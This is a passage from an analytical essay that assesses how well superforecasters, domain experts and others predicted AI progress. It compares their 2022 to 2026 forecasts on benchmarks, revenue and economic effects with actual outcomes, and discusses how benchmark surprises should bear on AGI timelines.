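The test is poorly suited to judging whether AGI forecasters moved too slowly. Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 30% and then to 50%. Movement is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.25. Because the forecaster moved and became less certain, the test counts this as too much movement, even if the forecaster started too low and climbed too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that checking whether the average change is zero works better for drift in one direction. In their simulations of 100 questions on which people started from a wrong probability, that check detected the problem 52% of the time, and their own test only 6%.

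The test would also need far more data than the AGI record provides. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, from independent questions. Samotsvety's 18-point revision contributes 0.18², or about 0.03, so reaching 3 would take more than 90 revisions of that size. The published AGI series contain perhaps a dozen revisions, all about the same event.

The test also requires forecasts stated as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person in some situation, so a series of expected dates can't fail the test. Median dates have much the same problem, and many groups publish nothing else. A panel such as LEAP could supply suitable data if it asked the same few dozen short-range questions every month until they resolved.

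Augenblick and Rabin did have enough data on more than 3,400 volunteers who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that the volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. But whether people overreact may depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. AGI forecasters who share this habit would overreact to minor model releases and underreact to GPT-4.

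### The 2022 forecasts that have come due

The pattern of revisions can't show whether the forecasters moved too slowly, so the best remaining evidence is their accuracy on shorter-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

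| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on every question. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts. That exaggerates how badly they did, because the outcomes weren't independent. Someone who had foreseen how much language models would improve would have raised several of these forecasts at once. The superforecasters' implied chance of all four outcomes could have been as high as 2.3%, their lowest forecast for any single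 question.

The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology in the same tournament, though both groups were too optimistic. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. A forecaster who doubts every promising technology will be right about most of them but will badly underestimate any that takes off.

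Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so the scores don't show whose views about 2100 to trust.

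Todd was harsher when discussing his 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030*. He put little weight on superforecasters' AGI dates from 2022 because they predated ChatGPT and came from people selected for forecasting near-term politics. These forecasters did not seem to know much about AI, and their forecasts of computing power had also been very wrong.

The XPT forecasts date from October 2022, so they show how far off superforecasters were before ChatGPT, but not whether they corrected the mistake quickly enough afterward.

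### Forecasts made after reasoning models

LEAP's forecasts are better evidence on that point because panelists made them after o1 and o3. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute with Todd's October 2026 comparison.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | below 32% for most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
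| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3.4 hours (experts) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | about 4% for most panelists | 5.7% |

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert did not expect a model to score 33% until the end of 2030. But the test was small. According to a comment on the results, the leading models had each solved one of its 15 problems when the survey opened, and GPT-5.2 later solved five, or 33%.

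The forecast for software tasks is the most revealing, since panelists could see the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the record as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Reaching 3.5 hours by the end of December would take 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one about every seven months. Kokotajlo had already published an estimated doubling time of four months, which would give more than six hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast six hours, and in October thought this was on track.

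So skilled forecasters were still underestimating AI in the spring of 2026, about seven months after the Forecasting Research Institute had published the XPT scores. This is stronger evidence of slowness than any pattern in the AGI dates, because the forecasters had a chance to learn from an earlier error but repeated it.

Todd's comparison is an imperfect test. He compared the panel's forecasts and his own with results so far on a handful of questions, and several of the deadlines were still two months away. An interim check is biased towards finding underestimates, because a record score can show that a forecast was too low before the deadline, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until the deadline arrives. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

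Todd also explained his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the new trend continued. He had also misjudged how scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score rises from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%, in the time it took to rise from 2% to 4%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

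Leaders of AI companies did better than the panel, though they expected advances too early rather than too late. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Progress on open mathematics problems surprised nearly everyone. AI researchers had expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, and Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard exercises with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making original discoveries.

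### People who expected AGI soon

A survey by the AI Digest shows that faster progress was foreseeable. The AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and the publisher's newsletter, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
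|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

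The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include o3, which some respondents had not yet taken into account.

The respondents' forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, but their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too optimistic. They expected higher FrontierMath scores by the end of 2025 than most LEAP panelists, who answered months later, expected by the end of 2026. But the respondents had chosen to take part, and many followed AI closely, so their success doesn't show that a typical forecaster could have done as well.

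Even this group underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the reason was that the $4.7 billion starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimated about $6.4 billion for the end of that year. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the corrected starting figure would give only $19.2 billion.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts for the following year than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be chance.

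### Whether benchmark surprises should change AGI dates

When Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, was arguing in public that AGI was decades away. Epoch AI points out a crucial difference between them, which is that Erdil considers benchmarks a less meaningful guide to how close AGI is than Lifland does. His later date therefore doesn't depend on slow benchmark progress. In Erdil (2025), *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, his median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away.

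Bayes' rule can describe the disagreement. Hana and Ivan each give a 20% chance to AGI by 2035 and a 10% chance to an AI getting a high score on some benchmark. An AI then gets that score.

| | Chance of the score if AGI comes by 2035 | Chance of the score if it doesn't | New chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 16% | 8.5% | 32% |
| Ivan | 10.4% | 9.9% | 21% |

The score surprised them equally, but Ivan hardly revises his date because he thinks the score was almost as likely if AGI comes late as if it comes early. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. Whether that person should also have moved their AGI date depends on how strongly they thought a gold medal would indicate when AGI will arrive.

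There are good reasons to side with Ivan on some tests. RE-Bench was designed to track AI's ability to do AI research, but Epoch AI notes that its tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication statistics and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI researchers' 2016 predictions for 32 practical milestones and judged them about right overall.

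Ivan's position was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. If benchmarks measured only skill at exercises, AI should have struggled with open mathematics problems, which have no known answers to learn from. Revenue is a separate measure, since customers decide what AI is worth to them, and they have spent more than even people with early AGI dates predicted. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay from 2026, argues that very long timelines would now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so the burden of proof is on people who expect that slowdown.

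That seems a good reason to move somewhat earlier, though not necessarily to Lifland's dates. Mathematics offers unusually clear ways to check an answer, and companies can pay a great deal for a tool that speeds up their staff but can't replace them. The Olympiad and FrontierMath also don't test Erdil's main doubts. He doesn't expect AI to improve itself explosively through better software alone, and he thinks AI agents will have trouble with things people find easy.

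### Where caution was right

Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by 2026 have been correct so far. Todd thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI's abilities, but he agrees that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected.

The evidence on jobs is less clear for particular groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall but no strong link to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. Effects on the whole economy remain hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

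Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2% in a typical medium-term official or private forecast. Experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Erdil also distinguishes the arrival of capable AI from its economic effects. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he expected American growth to pass 5% a year only in about 2055 to 2060, at least a decade after he expected remote work to be automated.

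The lack of unusual GDP growth is therefore weak evidence about whose AGI date is better. A superforecaster who expected AGI in 2060 and an AI researcher who expected it in 2030 could both have predicted the 2026 GDP figures correctly.
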